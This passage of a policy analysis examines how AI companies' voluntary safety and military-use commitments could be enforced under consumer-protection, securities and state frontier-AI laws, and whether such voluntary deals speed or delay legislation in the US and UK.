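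OpenAI's description of its red lines as "contractual restrictions" is a factual claim, so these laws could apply if it were false. The boycott of ChatGPT in March is good evidence that some customers cared about the company's military terms. But OpenAI maintains that its agreement reflects the red lines, and a regulator would need the full contract to prove otherwise. The Federal Trade Commission is part of the same government that signed the contract and blacked out parts of it. A state attorney general would be more independent but would probably struggle to get classified terms.

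Anthropic is now a listed company, so securities law also matters. Federal law bars a company from knowingly or recklessly misleading investors about facts they would consider important. This applies to private share sales too, so it also covers OpenAI's investors. Investors who bought shares in a public offering have an easier case, because they can sue over a seriously misleading statement in the offering documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors could sue, for example, if Anthropic falsely told shareholders that it had hired an outside auditor and the statement was important enough to affect the value of the shares. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would rarely support a lawsuit, because courts usually consider such language too vague for investors to rely on.

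Both kinds of law punish a company for misleading people about its promises, but seldom for dropping a promise openly, as Google did with its pledge on weapons in 2025. If Anthropic announced that it had missed the accord's deadline, investors would have little to sue over. A company that wants to avoid liability can therefore promise less, or announce any change to its policy.

A statute can require a company to keep its published promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote the accord's outside audits into its framework, California could enforce them. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change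 within 30 days. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

The California law would do little about the disputes with the Pentagon. It defines catastrophic risk mainly by mass casualties, very large financial damage and loss of control over a model, and it expressly excludes lawful federal government activity. A framework therefore does not have to address lawful military surveillance or targeting. If a company voluntarily banned these uses in its framework, the state might have no power to enforce the ban.

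### Do voluntary deals lead to law or delay it?

The California law is also the best evidence that voluntary practice can lead to legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, when no law required them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to do the same. By the time California made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, lawmakers had examples to look at, and companies could not easily claim that writing one was impossible.

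Testing has built up practical knowledge in a similar way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that other governments have set up similar institutes, several of which use Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models. AISI could do this work without waiting for Parliament. If Parliament later gave it the power to demand access, it would already have the staff and methods to use that power. The signatories of the White House accord likewise wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

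The case against voluntary deals is that politicians can point to them instead of passing a law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but more than two years later AISI still depended on the companies' goodwill. At the end of November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to check how developers manage risks. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. It is hard to prove that voluntary access caused the delay, since ministers may also have feared driving away investment or annoying Washington.

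In the United States the link is clearer, because Trump presented self-policing as an alternative to regulation. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring judged that the White House had apparently moved in the opposite direction from its June order on reviewing models, despite growing calls for rules. The firm adds that a new government task force, created on 4 October, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February. Congress could wait for that report, and then wait to see whether the accord works.

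Even a government requirement can disappear quickly if it does not rest on a statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted.

Voluntary deals seem most useful to lawmakers when they leave a public record. The published frameworks gave California something to copy. A confidential review process gives Congress very little to work from, which is why the coalition wanted the White House to release its framework while Congress was considering AI legislation. The companies' minimum standards, due by 31 January, could also help lawmakers if published, but the reported commitments do not require publication.

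The voluntary deals contain almost nothing on surveillance or autonomous weapons that a legislature could adopt. The British memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ElevenLabs do not bar the government from any particular use of AI, and neither does the accord. A legislature writing a law on those subjects would have to draw on the contract terms that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated, the Pentagon's own directive, or proposals like the five-second rule.
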